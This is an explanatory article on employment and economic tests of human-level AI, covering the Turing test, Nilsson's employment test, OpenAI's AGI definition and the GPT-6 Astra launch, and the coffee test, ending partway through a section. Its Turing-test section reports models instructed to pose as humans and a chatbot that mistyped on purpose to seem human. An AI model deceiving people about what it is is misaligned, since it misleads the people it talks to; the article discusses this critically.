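# Employment and economic tests of human-level AI

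## Why work was proposed as a test instead of conversation

Employment and economic tests of artificial intelligence (AI) judge a machine by whether it can do work, such as holding people's jobs, managing a household chore or running a business at a profit. Researchers and technology executives have proposed such tests since the 2000s, mostly as ways to recognise human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the range of things people can do. Human-level AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that authors and companies define differently. The tests differ largely in which human abilities they include. All of them are reactions to an older test in which the machine only has to talk.

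### The Turing test and its critics

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now run, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Typing hides looks and voice, as Turing intended, since he wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He also thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human activity. That breadth is the best argument for the test, because a machine would seem to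 need a great deal of general ability to talk sensibly about anything a judge may raise.

For decades no program came near passing the Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of five-minute games, and GPT-5 in 59% of fifteen-minute games. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without such instructions, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%.

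Other experimenters dispute whether this settles the matter. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one judge mistook the older GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that the earlier passes happened because the games were short. But Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit when they ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Of their 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample that small could hide a modest advantage for the judges, but not one as large as Temtsin and colleagues found, so the age of the model probably matters more than the time limit.

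Complaints about the test are much older than these results. In 1995 two AI researchers, Hayes and Ford, objected in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that a machine wins by deceiving, since it has to hide whatever it does better than people and keep managing the impression it gives. They mention a winner of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest modelled on Turing's game, which sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. They wrote that anyone who set out to pass would have to build "an artificial con artist". Jones later made a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that for the models the test "is a game about lying". The transcripts support him fairly well. Interrogators tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games, while small talk came up in 61%, and a lack of knowledge was one of the better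 clues for identifying the human.

Hayes and Ford also pointed out that the test leaves out vision and robotics. Turing did this deliberately, but it means that a machine could pass by talking knowledgeably about plumbing without having to do any. They also objected that the test is all or nothing, so it gives no measure of partial progress. A machine passes when a judge fails to find a difference, which may only mean that the judge asked dull questions. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges chose it over the real person 23% of the time, which is well below chance and suggests they were not merely guessing, but is still high for such a simple program.

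The main complaint that turned attention towards work was that passing the Turing test shows little about what a machine can do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made this complaint in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He argued that language models had all but passed the test, yet people were hardly any clearer about what AI could achieve in the world or what it would do to society. Hayes and Ford were writing in 1995, when the test still looked so hard that nobody who declared it an immediate research goal would have been taken seriously. They wanted the field to build useful machines instead of imitation people. Their argument also counts against some of the proposed replacements, because a test that counts human jobs still measures machines against humans.

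### How a test can go wrong

An operational definition defines a term by what one would have to observe for it to apply, as when a doctor defines fever as a body temperature of 38°C or more. Turing's game can serve as an operational definition of machine intelligence, and the work tests are attempts at others. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, sets out several such definitions in reply to the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. It leans towards the employment test as a working definition for the time being.

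Most such definitions rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. In a driving test, for example, half an hour with an examiner stands in for years of driving alone. A proxy is only as good as its link to what it stands in for, and a link that holds for people may not hold for machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, makes this point about exams, whose designers assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence.

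That assumption failed for chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) observe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

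Deep Blue illustrates one of the two ways a test can go wrong, which is that a machine can pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is called gaming the test, and it requires no dishonesty. MIRI gives the example of Google's early driverless car. An AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, but Google's engineers had mapped the roads in great detail beforehand, which removed much of the problem.

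The test can also fail a machine that has the ability it is meant to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes an intelligent machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, so a judge could identify it by asking whether it was a machine. Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly at his game for that reason. He called this a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play the game well. He was treating a pass as good evidence of intelligence and drawing no conclusion from a failure. That defence is harder to use for a test that scores machines by the share of human jobs they can do, because every job a machine cannot do lowers its score. A system with no hands would score lower for every job that needs them, however well it reasons.

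### Tasks, jobs and actual use

The distinction between a task and an occupation matters when work is the test. A task is a single piece of work, while an occupation is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that makes up a job. Booking an appointment is a task. A receptionist books appointments, but also decides who may interrupt a meeting, placates visitors who have waited an hour, and sorts things out when two people arrive for the same slot. Software that books every appointment correctly still leaves much of the job undone. Nóra Révai notes in a contribution for the OECD that new technology usually transforms jobs and tasks instead of replacing them outright, so the job that a tester set out to automate may have changed by the time a machine can do it.

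Capability, or what a system could do if people used it, also differs from deployment, or what people actually use it for. A supermarket may own enough self-checkout machines to serve every customer and still staff its tills, because some shoppers prefer a person and the manager worries about theft. Counting the cashiers would not show what the machines can do. Employment figures don't show what AI can do for the same reason. People may keep doing a job that a machine could do because of cost, law or habit. A job may also disappear because nobody wants the product any longer, even if no machine has learned to do it.

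### Three tests of work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

The coffee test, also called the Wozniak test, comes from a 2007 magazine interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a house it had never seen before. By 2012, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues had turned his prediction into a test in which the robot must find the coffee and the machine and figure out the buttons for itself.

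In Suleyman's Modern Turing test, proposed in 2023, an AI starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. People may approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign contracts, but the AI has to do the rest.

| Test | What one observes | Who judges | Does it need a body? | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test (1950) | Typed conversation | A human interrogator | No | Judges cannot reliably pick out the person |
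| Employment test (2005) | Performance of human jobs | Whoever decides that the work is acceptable; MIRI suggested vocational exams | For many of the jobs, such as dishwasher or roofer's helper | No single line: the score is the fraction of jobs |
| Coffee test (2007 remark, test by 2012) | One chore in an unfamiliar home | Anyone watching | Yes | A cup of coffee |
| Modern Turing test (2023) | A business run mostly by an AI | Customers, through what they buy, and then the accounts | No | $1 million from $100,000 in a few months |

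None of the work tests requires the machine to pass as a person, so the complaint about con artists does not apply to them, at least as the rules are written. Only Nilsson's test allows for partial success. The tests also differ greatly in scope. The coffee test covers one chore, while maid and housekeeping cleaner is just one of the jobs Nilsson lists as examples, and Foresight Institute notes that it includes that chore and more.

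The proposers also differ in what they want to measure. In lecture slides from 2008, Nilsson listed the employment test beside Turing's under the question of how one would know whether a computer system is intelligent. Suleyman wants to know whether an AI can have a meaningful effect in the world. He says his test is not meant to measure intelligence "as such", and he expects an AI to pass it well before AGI. The objection that earning money does not measure intelligence therefore applies much more to Nilsson's test than to Suleyman's.

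Beyond that general objection, people disagree on four more specific questions. One is whether success at a single chore shows general ability. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes sight, dexterity and some common sense about where people keep things, but an engineer might build a robot that works well only in kitchens. Another is whether completing tasks amounts to doing a job. Evaluators can grade a machine on separate pieces of paid work far more easily than they can watch it hold a position for a year, but it is unclear how well its results on those pieces predict its performance in the position.

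People also disagree about whether profit shows ability. A trader can be lucky, and a business can make money by cheating its customers. Suleyman thinks a pass on his test would transform the economy, and calls it "a seismic moment for the world economy". But a pass would demonstrate a capability, and the economy would change only when firms and households used it.

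## Nilsson's view: human-level AI can do the jobs people do

Nilsson proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article for *AI Magazine*. He thought colleagues who said they were aiming at human-level AI should accept that this committed them to building machines that could do most of the work people are paid for.

### The argument

Nilsson reasoned that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. His measure of progress was therefore the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. As examples, he listed 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, an online list of vacancies and occupations, including financial examiners, geographers, security guards and people who pack boxes by hand. He wrote in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the slides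 for a Stanford lecture, that the full list had more than 1,500 jobs.

Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. His answer, which the Foresight Institute quotes, was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People do all those jobs, so a machine that can't do them has not reached human level.

This is a good reply to someone who finds the test too hard. If human-level AI implies the ability to do the jobs, then a machine that cannot do them is not human-level. But a machine that can do them is not necessarily human-level, since a large enough collection of narrow programs might also manage it. Nilsson's argument therefore only supports drawing a conclusion when a machine fails, whereas Turing had relied on a machine passing.

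Nilsson also never settled how many jobs would be enough. In the article, he referred in one place to "many" of the things humans can do and in another to most of the tasks they perform for pay. When an interviewer later asked him when human-level AI would arrive, he set the threshold at around 80% of jobs, done at least as well as people do them. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, he wrote that a true human-level AI could perform any task that a person can. A machine that could do 90% of jobs would meet the first three standards but not the last.

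### Capability, and one system that can learn

Nilsson first wrote that programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Later in the article he clarified that a machine passes if it is able to automate those jobs, even if nobody loses a job to it. MIRI reports that part of his reason was that many present jobs would probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

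This rule is harder to apply than a count of redundancies, though, because the capability to automate a job is harder to observe. Someone has to set up a trial and decide how long it should last and what counts as an acceptable roofer's helper.

Nilsson argued against building a special-purpose system for each of the thousands of jobs. He wanted a single general-purpose, educable system that would start with a limited but still extensive set of built-in abilities and learn the rest, partly by being taught. His lecture slides suggest that the idea came from Turing. They open with Turing's remark that one universal computer makes it unnecessary to build a different machine for each job, because people can program the same machine to do all of them. Nilsson's system would replace much of that programming with teaching.

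This demand closes much of the gap in the argument. A single system that had learned 1,000 jobs from instruction and practice would be hard to dismiss as a bundle of tricks, and it could probably learn the next job too. But the scoring rule doesn't include the demand. The fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably is the same whether one machine does them all or 1,000 machines do one each. Anyone who uses the employment test to measure general ability therefore has to add a condition about learning, such as a limit on how much preparation the system may have for each job.

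Nilsson thought about AI and paid work long before he based a test of human-level AI on jobs. In *Artificial intelligence, employment, and income* (1984), he described the view that AI, like earlier kinds of automation, might shift people between types of job without reducing the total number of jobs. He thought this view rested on "an overly conservative appraisal of the real potential of artificial intelligence". Earlier machines had replaced muscle and routine, but AI would do tasks that needed reasoning, judgment and perception. About three decades later, he argued more fully that machines would also be able to do many of the new jobs. Someone can reject this forecast about employment and still accept the test.

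The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to the goal more than to the measure. He discusses Nilsson's claim that human-level AI would make most paid tasks automatable, and warns of a "Turing Trap". If machines replace workers instead of making them more productive, wealth and power may become concentrated, and people without power may be unable to improve their position. If researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs AI can automate, a tool that makes a nurse twice as effective doesn't count. This is a real drawback in a research target, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out whether human-level AI has arrived.

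### Scoring the 22 jobs

The fraction of jobs sounds like a definite number, but it depends on how one counts. Suppose that a machine can do all the desk jobs in Nilsson's sample and none of those that need hands or a presence on the spot. A reasonable division puts ten jobs on the desk side:

- meeting and convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, library assistant
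- procurement and sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer, marriage and family counselor

The other twelve are physical or need someone there:

- maid and housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm, greenhouse or nursery worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer
- lodging manager, tour guide and escort, engine and other machine assembler, security guard, retail salesperson, hand packer and packager

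The machine scores 10 out of 22, or 45%, when each occupation counts equally. The table also weights the jobs by workers and by pay, using heavily rounded figures close to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for 2023. These figures are precise enough only to show the proportions. The bureau counts home health aides together with personal care aides, which makes that group larger than Nilsson's job title suggests.

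| Group | Occupations | Workers (millions) | Average yearly pay | Wage bill ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | 1 | 1.0 | $37,000 | 37 |
| Paralegals | 1 | 0.35 | $66,000 | 23 |
| Other desk jobs | 8 | 0.5 | $80,000 | 40 |
| **All desk jobs** | **10** | **1.85** | | **100** |
| Home health and personal care aides | 1 | 3.7 | $35,000 | 130 |
| Retail salespeople | 1 | 3.7 | $36,000 | 133 |
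| Other physical or on-the-spot jobs | 10 | 3.5 | $37,000 | 130 |
| **All physical or on-the-spot jobs** | **12** | **10.9** | | **393** |
| **Desk jobs as a share of the total** | **45%** | **15%** | | **20%** |

The same machine scores 45% by number of occupations, 15% by workers and 20% by wages. The score by workers is low because home care and retail sales together employ more than half the people in the 22 occupations. The score by wages is a little higher because programmers and sales engineers earn more than dishwashers.

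The division into desk and physical jobs is also debatable, and reclassifying one occupation can change a score substantially. If receptionists are counted as physical workers because they have to greet visitors in person, the score by occupations falls only from 45% to 41%, but the score by workers falls from 15% to about 7%, because receptionists make up more than half of the desk workers.

The right count depends on its purpose. For Nilsson's, counting occupations seems best, since a million receptionists doing much the same work show no wider a range of ability than one does. But the result depends on how the compiler of the list divides work into occupations. A list that splits engineers into twenty kinds and groups all cleaners together will favour a machine that is good at engineering. Someone interested in the effect on workers should count workers, and someone interested in the value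 of the work might count wages.

The wage bill is the worst of the three as a measure of ability, because changes in pay can alter the machine's score even when its abilities stay the same. If the pay of care aides doubled, the machine's score would drop from 20% to about 16%.

### An exam for every job

Nilsson left open who decides whether a machine does a job acceptably. In MIRI's 2013 discussion of the test, Luke Muehlhauser suggested using vocational exams. Someone would draw up a fixed list of economically important jobs and produce an exam for each. His example is the US commercial driver's licence, which requires both a written exam and a driving exam. The machine's score would be its performance across all the exams.

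A fixed list of job exams has advantages over an open-ended trial. The list stays the same from year to year, so a rising score means better machines, and people already accept many such exams as good enough grounds for letting someone drive a lorry or wire a house. But a fixed list also goes out of date, and one drawn up when people still travelled by carriage might now be giving machines marks for making buggy whips.

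Davis raised a harder problem with exams in general, which is that examiners leave out whatever they can take for granted in people. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, or can explain to a warehouse manager why the delivery is late. Almost every adult can do these things, so testing them would waste time. Davis adds that a machine's score in the old human role may be a poor guide to its usefulness. For example, a machine could fail the exam for library assistants and still make most of their work unnecessary.

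Muehlhauser worried that the test might be unfair, because he doubted that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. Every human would then fail a test for "human-level" AI. In his reply to his colleagues, Nilsson glosses over the fact that no one person does all the jobs that humans do collectively. Almost anyone could do some of the jobs on his list on the first day, but others take years of training, and few financial examiners could also repair lawnmower engines and counsel couples through a separation.

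Muehlhauser answered that people are limited mostly by time. He thought many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. A machine with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could do that training much sooner, provided that it had the general intelligence the exams are meant to detect. This defence is reasonable, and it makes the test one of learning again. It also means that a machine that passed would show ability well beyond that of any one person. Muehlhauser ranked the employment test as apparently the hardest of four possible definitions of AGI, above the Turing test, the coffee test and Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree.

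A machine that matched one competent adult would do badly on all these counts. It might be able to learn any job on the list in a few months or years, yet be able to do only two or three at any one time. If "human-level" means as capable as a typical human, the better measure would be how quickly the machine can learn an unfamiliar job.

### OpenAI's definition

The best-known later version of the employment test is OpenAI's definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the plan as an attempt to make machines smarter than people, which treats work and intelligence as the same thing.

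The definition asks for more than Nilsson did in one respect, since the systems have to outperform people where he wanted only acceptable work. It asks for less in another, because it stops at "most" of the work and leaves out anything without economic value. Nearly every word in it needs a further decision before anyone could apply it:

- "Highly autonomous" sets no limit on how often a person may step in to approve or correct the work.
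- "Systems" is plural, so it is unclear whether one system must do the work or whether a different one for each trade would count.
- "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system may draft a contract slightly worse than a lawyer does, for a thousandth of the price.
- "Humans" might mean average workers, the best specialists, or people using the same software.
- "Most" needs a unit, and the 22 jobs show how much the unit matters.
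- "Economically valuable work" could cover everything people are paid for, or could also include unpaid work such as raising one's own children. It could also mean separate tasks or whole occupations.

The imaginary desk machine would fall short of "most" on all three counts, at 45%, 15% and 20%. If "work" means only work that people do at a computer, the machine would pass with 100%. So whether it passes can depend entirely on whether physical labour counts as work, which the charter doesn't specify.

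Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questions why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she calls economic value a value judgement that depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. For example, the care aides in the table are one of the two largest groups of workers, but a measure based on wages counts each of them for less than half as much as a programmer.

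OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson finds this no better, since it doesn't say which humans, at what, or with which tools. She is right that it is harder to measure than the charter's version, which at least refers to things people can check. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, avoided the problem in *Our principles* (2026) by restating the company's aim of making sure that AGI benefits everyone without defining AGI.

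### The claim to have entered the AGI era

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI itself was not officially calling the model AGI (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

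Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had recently called AGI very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

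Brockman stressed computer use as evidence: the model operates ordinary software through the screen as a person would. He said that it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than any human. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman saw this as a possible start of the AGI era, and that he now thought AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected. Computer use helps with perhaps ten of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list, but it does not let a machine help a roofer.

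Forlini's article also shows how easily the standard shifts. She gives OpenAI's earlier definition as a system that can do "all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans". The charter says "most" rather than "all", and it requires systems to outperform people, while her version also accepts equal performance. A system that did 60% of all work better than people but could not do the rest would be AGI under the charter but fall far short of her version.

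The launch did not properly test either version. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, on which the model scored 41.4%, more than double the previous model's score. That is rapid progress, but a few office benchmarks cannot establish a claim about most of the work in an economy.

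The result that received most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 99.9% in a setup that preserved its internal reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

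Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October 2026, reports the more hostile view that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that the setup matters a great deal. But ARC Prize says the difference is memory between moves, which is hardly a trick, and even the lower score is above the 48% that TechRepublic gives for the average human tester. The charge therefore looks weak for this benchmark, though it may hold elsewhere.

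ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is much closer to Nilsson's idea of an educable system than OpenAI's definition is. By this standard, how much instruction and practice Astra needs to learn a new job would matter far more than how many jobs it can do today.

Other replies were more dismissive, and some addressed a different claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he fully expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He may well be right, but OpenAI's charter doesn't require AGI to have all human capabilities, and a system could fail at something trivial and still outperform people at most paid work. Walsh also doubts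 that there can ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

Johnson rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. This is a strong criticism of Brockman for announcing an era, but a weaker reason to believe that Astra is not AGI, because without a definition nobody can establish that either. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but his endorsement is weak evidence because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

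The most natural reading of the charter includes physical work, and on that reading the claim fails. A model that operates software can't outperform humans at most work, because too many people work in kitchens, shops, warehouses and other people's homes. If the definition covers only work done at a computer, the claim is much more plausible, and it depends on whether the model can do whole jobs or only many of the tasks in them.

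### Every task or every occupation

A series of surveys shows how much that last distinction affects what people expect. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would reach the human level. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports the answers of 352 researchers. One version of the question asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast gave this an even chance within about 45 years. Another version asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast gave this an even chance within about 120 years.

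These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be at most slightly later than the first. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, because respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, which is the same rule Nilsson applies to capability.

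Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. It is harder to agree that machines will one day do "every task" after picturing a surgeon whose patient starts to bleed. Some respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong. The survey cannot separate these explanations. I give most weight to the wording and order of the questions, because it is hard to believe that responsibility alone explains a 75-year difference.

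The gap remained seven years later, when Grace and her colleagues put the questions to 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median date for an even chance was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164, but they were still 69 years apart. These forecasts are now historical, since the respondents gave them about three years before Astra, but the effect of the wording doesn't depend on how accurate they were.

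Nilsson forecast when machines would be able to do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Although his forecast was about jobs, its dates are much closer to the researchers' dates for tasks than to their dates for occupations. His lower threshold probably explains much of the difference, because it leaves out the hardest fifth of jobs, while a forecast for every occupation has to include them.

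## The coffee test: one ordinary chore in an unfamiliar house

The coffee test replaces Nilsson's long list of jobs with one chore that many adults do with little thought. Wozniak made only the prediction behind the test, though people often say he proposed the test itself.

### Wozniak's prediction

Wozniak made the remark in an interview with the Brazilian technology magazine *IDG Now*, and MIRI traces it to *PC World* of 19 July 2007. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from four days later, quotes him at length. The interviewer asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, and Wozniak answered that it was, but very slowly. He expected each robot to be good at a single job, and predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He then said there would never be artificial intelligence at all, which seems to contradict the start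 of his answer.

The house comes from his explanation, in which he described a robot making its way to a house, opening the door, taking a wrong turn, going back, finding the kitchen and spotting something that might be a coffee machine. He thought people needed 10 or 20 years of life to learn all this. He thought a computer would have to learn it too, partly by watching people make coffee, because nobody could write a program for it.

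The blogger disagreed with almost every step, arguing that a three-year-old could probably boil a kettle if tall enough to reach it, and that a visitor finds a friend's kitchen in seconds. The blogger also argued that a machine doesn't have to learn a task just because the task is complex. Deep Blue's programmers did the learning themselves and wrote the results into the program, and the blogger thought this would work for any task that people fully understood in advance.

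But people can't fully understand this task in advance, as they can the rules of chess, because programmers don't know where a stranger keeps the coffee filters. Wozniak was largely right that robots would have to learn chores from people, but he was wrong to treat this as a reason they never would. A roboticist told Scientific American that robots now learn such tasks from demonstration. Someone guides the robot through the task hundreds of times by teleoperation (remote control), and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

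Wozniak's pessimism was not very settled. Two months after the interview, Vizard (2007), in *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the field had caught his imagination. According to Assembly Magazine, he also challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, which he thought was a good goal for some 15-year-old inventor. So the usual story is partly true, although a challenge to inventors is not a measure of human-level AI.

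### The rules of 2012

Adams and colleagues gave the remark its rules. The twelve authors, Goertzel among them, drew on a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 that tried to map a route to AGI. In 2012 they described seven scenarios for testing progress, which ranged from learning unknown video games to attending a high school class. The one they named the Wozniak test takes place in a stranger's home:

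1. The team puts the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment, and the robot rings the bell or knocks.
2. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself and enters once it has an invitation.
3. It finds the kitchen, and then the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in another room.

The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and it will have to ask at least one, because it can't see how somebody likes their coffee. Nobody may physically help it.

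The rule about the householder is sensible, because a member of the team would know which phrases the robot understands and might clear the hallway without thinking. A stranger will give directions like "the filters are in the drawer under the thing with the plants on it."

Some of the difficulty comes before the robot reaches the kitchen. Adams and colleagues say it must respond appropriately if it knocks on the wrong door, if nobody is home or if the householder doesn't want it inside. In the last case, that presumably means leaving without making coffee. Once indoors, it must avoid people, walls, furniture and pets. Even with a floor plan, it would have to watch for pets. If the householder gestures, the robot has to work out whether to take the path they are pointing to or follow them.

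In the kitchen, the robot must recognise equipment it has never seen and make sense of a remark such as "the coffee's in that cabinet over there". To pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, it may need to keep predicting how the pot and the liquid will behave and adjust its grip. Parts may also be missing. A drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator needs its lid, because boiling water rises through a tube, hits the lid and falls back through the grounds. Without the lid, the water would spray over the stove. The authors suggest that a robot might work out the lid's purpose from basic physics or infer it from having seen many pots in use. The robot also has to plan everything from the path of its arm to the order of the brewing steps.

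Researchers had already worked on all these abilities separately, but Adams and colleagues thought the real advance would be to coordinate them towards one goal. In an ordinary experiment, a researcher sets up the problem beforehand, for example by giving a vision program a photograph and asking it to find the cup. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. If yesterday's wet grounds are still in the filter basket, the robot has to check for them without being told to, or the coffee will be bad even if it does every later step correctly.

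A small experiment from December 2025 separated this kind of thinking from the physical work. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, the writer acted as the robot's body, sending photographs to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its directions. By the writer's count, the model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. The writer guessed that an experienced person would take about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which works out to one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes came at that rate throughout, the model would complete the whole job without one only about 5% of the time. This was a single attempt with a model that is now well behind the best, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. But the model failed even with a person doing the physical work, so handling was clearly not the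 only obstacle.

### Why the authors thought coffee was enough

Adams and colleagues considered the task hard enough to serve as the equivalent of the Turing test for an AI with a body. But they noted that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and that a week of watching and practising in different homes would prepare a child for the vast majority of kitchens. The coffee test therefore avoids the unfairness that worried Muehlhauser in the employment test.

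The estimate that a child can learn to make coffee in a week is consistent with Wozniak's 10 or 20 years, because the child has already spent ten years learning how doors, cupboards, liquids and grown-ups behave. The test is meant to detect that background knowledge, and making coffee is a convenient way to draw on it.

The authors also argued that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Engineers could give the robot a database of every coffee maker ever manufactured, but programming the movements for each one in advance would be too expensive because worktops, containers and scoops vary so much. The only reasonably economical approach would be to build a robot with general learning skills, which could also learn any similar domestic chore.

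That conclusion is modest, since a robot that can learn to load a dishwasher may still be bad at paralegal work. It also depends on a guess about costs, and a company with enough recordings of people making coffee might find a cheaper way to pass the test.

Adams and colleagues were more concerned about cheating on long lists of tasks. A team could write a separate narrow program for each task and add a simple switch to choose between them, which they called the "big switch statement" approach. The coffee test should be harder to pass this way, because nobody tells the machine which small task comes next. Even so, they did not expect the coffee test to be enough by itself, and they recommended giving a would-be AGI a few dozen related tasks in an environment that its builders had not known in advance.

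They describe the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's employment test. A robot that fails it can't do all the jobs on Nilsson's list, but passing shows only that the robot can do a small part of a few of them. On their map of the route to AGI, Nilsson's standard is the destination and the coffee test is a milestone.

In his 2013 ranking, Muehlhauser guessed that the coffee test was harder than the Turing test but easier than earning a university degree. The comparison with the Turing test has held up well. Language models have passed versions of that test, whereas Epoch AI finds that self-navigating robots are in commercial use but robots for most household tasks are not. It now looks doubtful that the coffee test is easier than a degree, because most of a degree is reading, writing and sitting exams, and AI has become much better at those than at housework.

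### Shorter and stricter versions

In 2012, Goertzel and his colleagues published a shorter version that requires the robot only to work out how to make coffee in an average American house. This version doesn't mention a householder, so the robot doesn't have to explain itself, ask about milk or carry a full cup to anyone.

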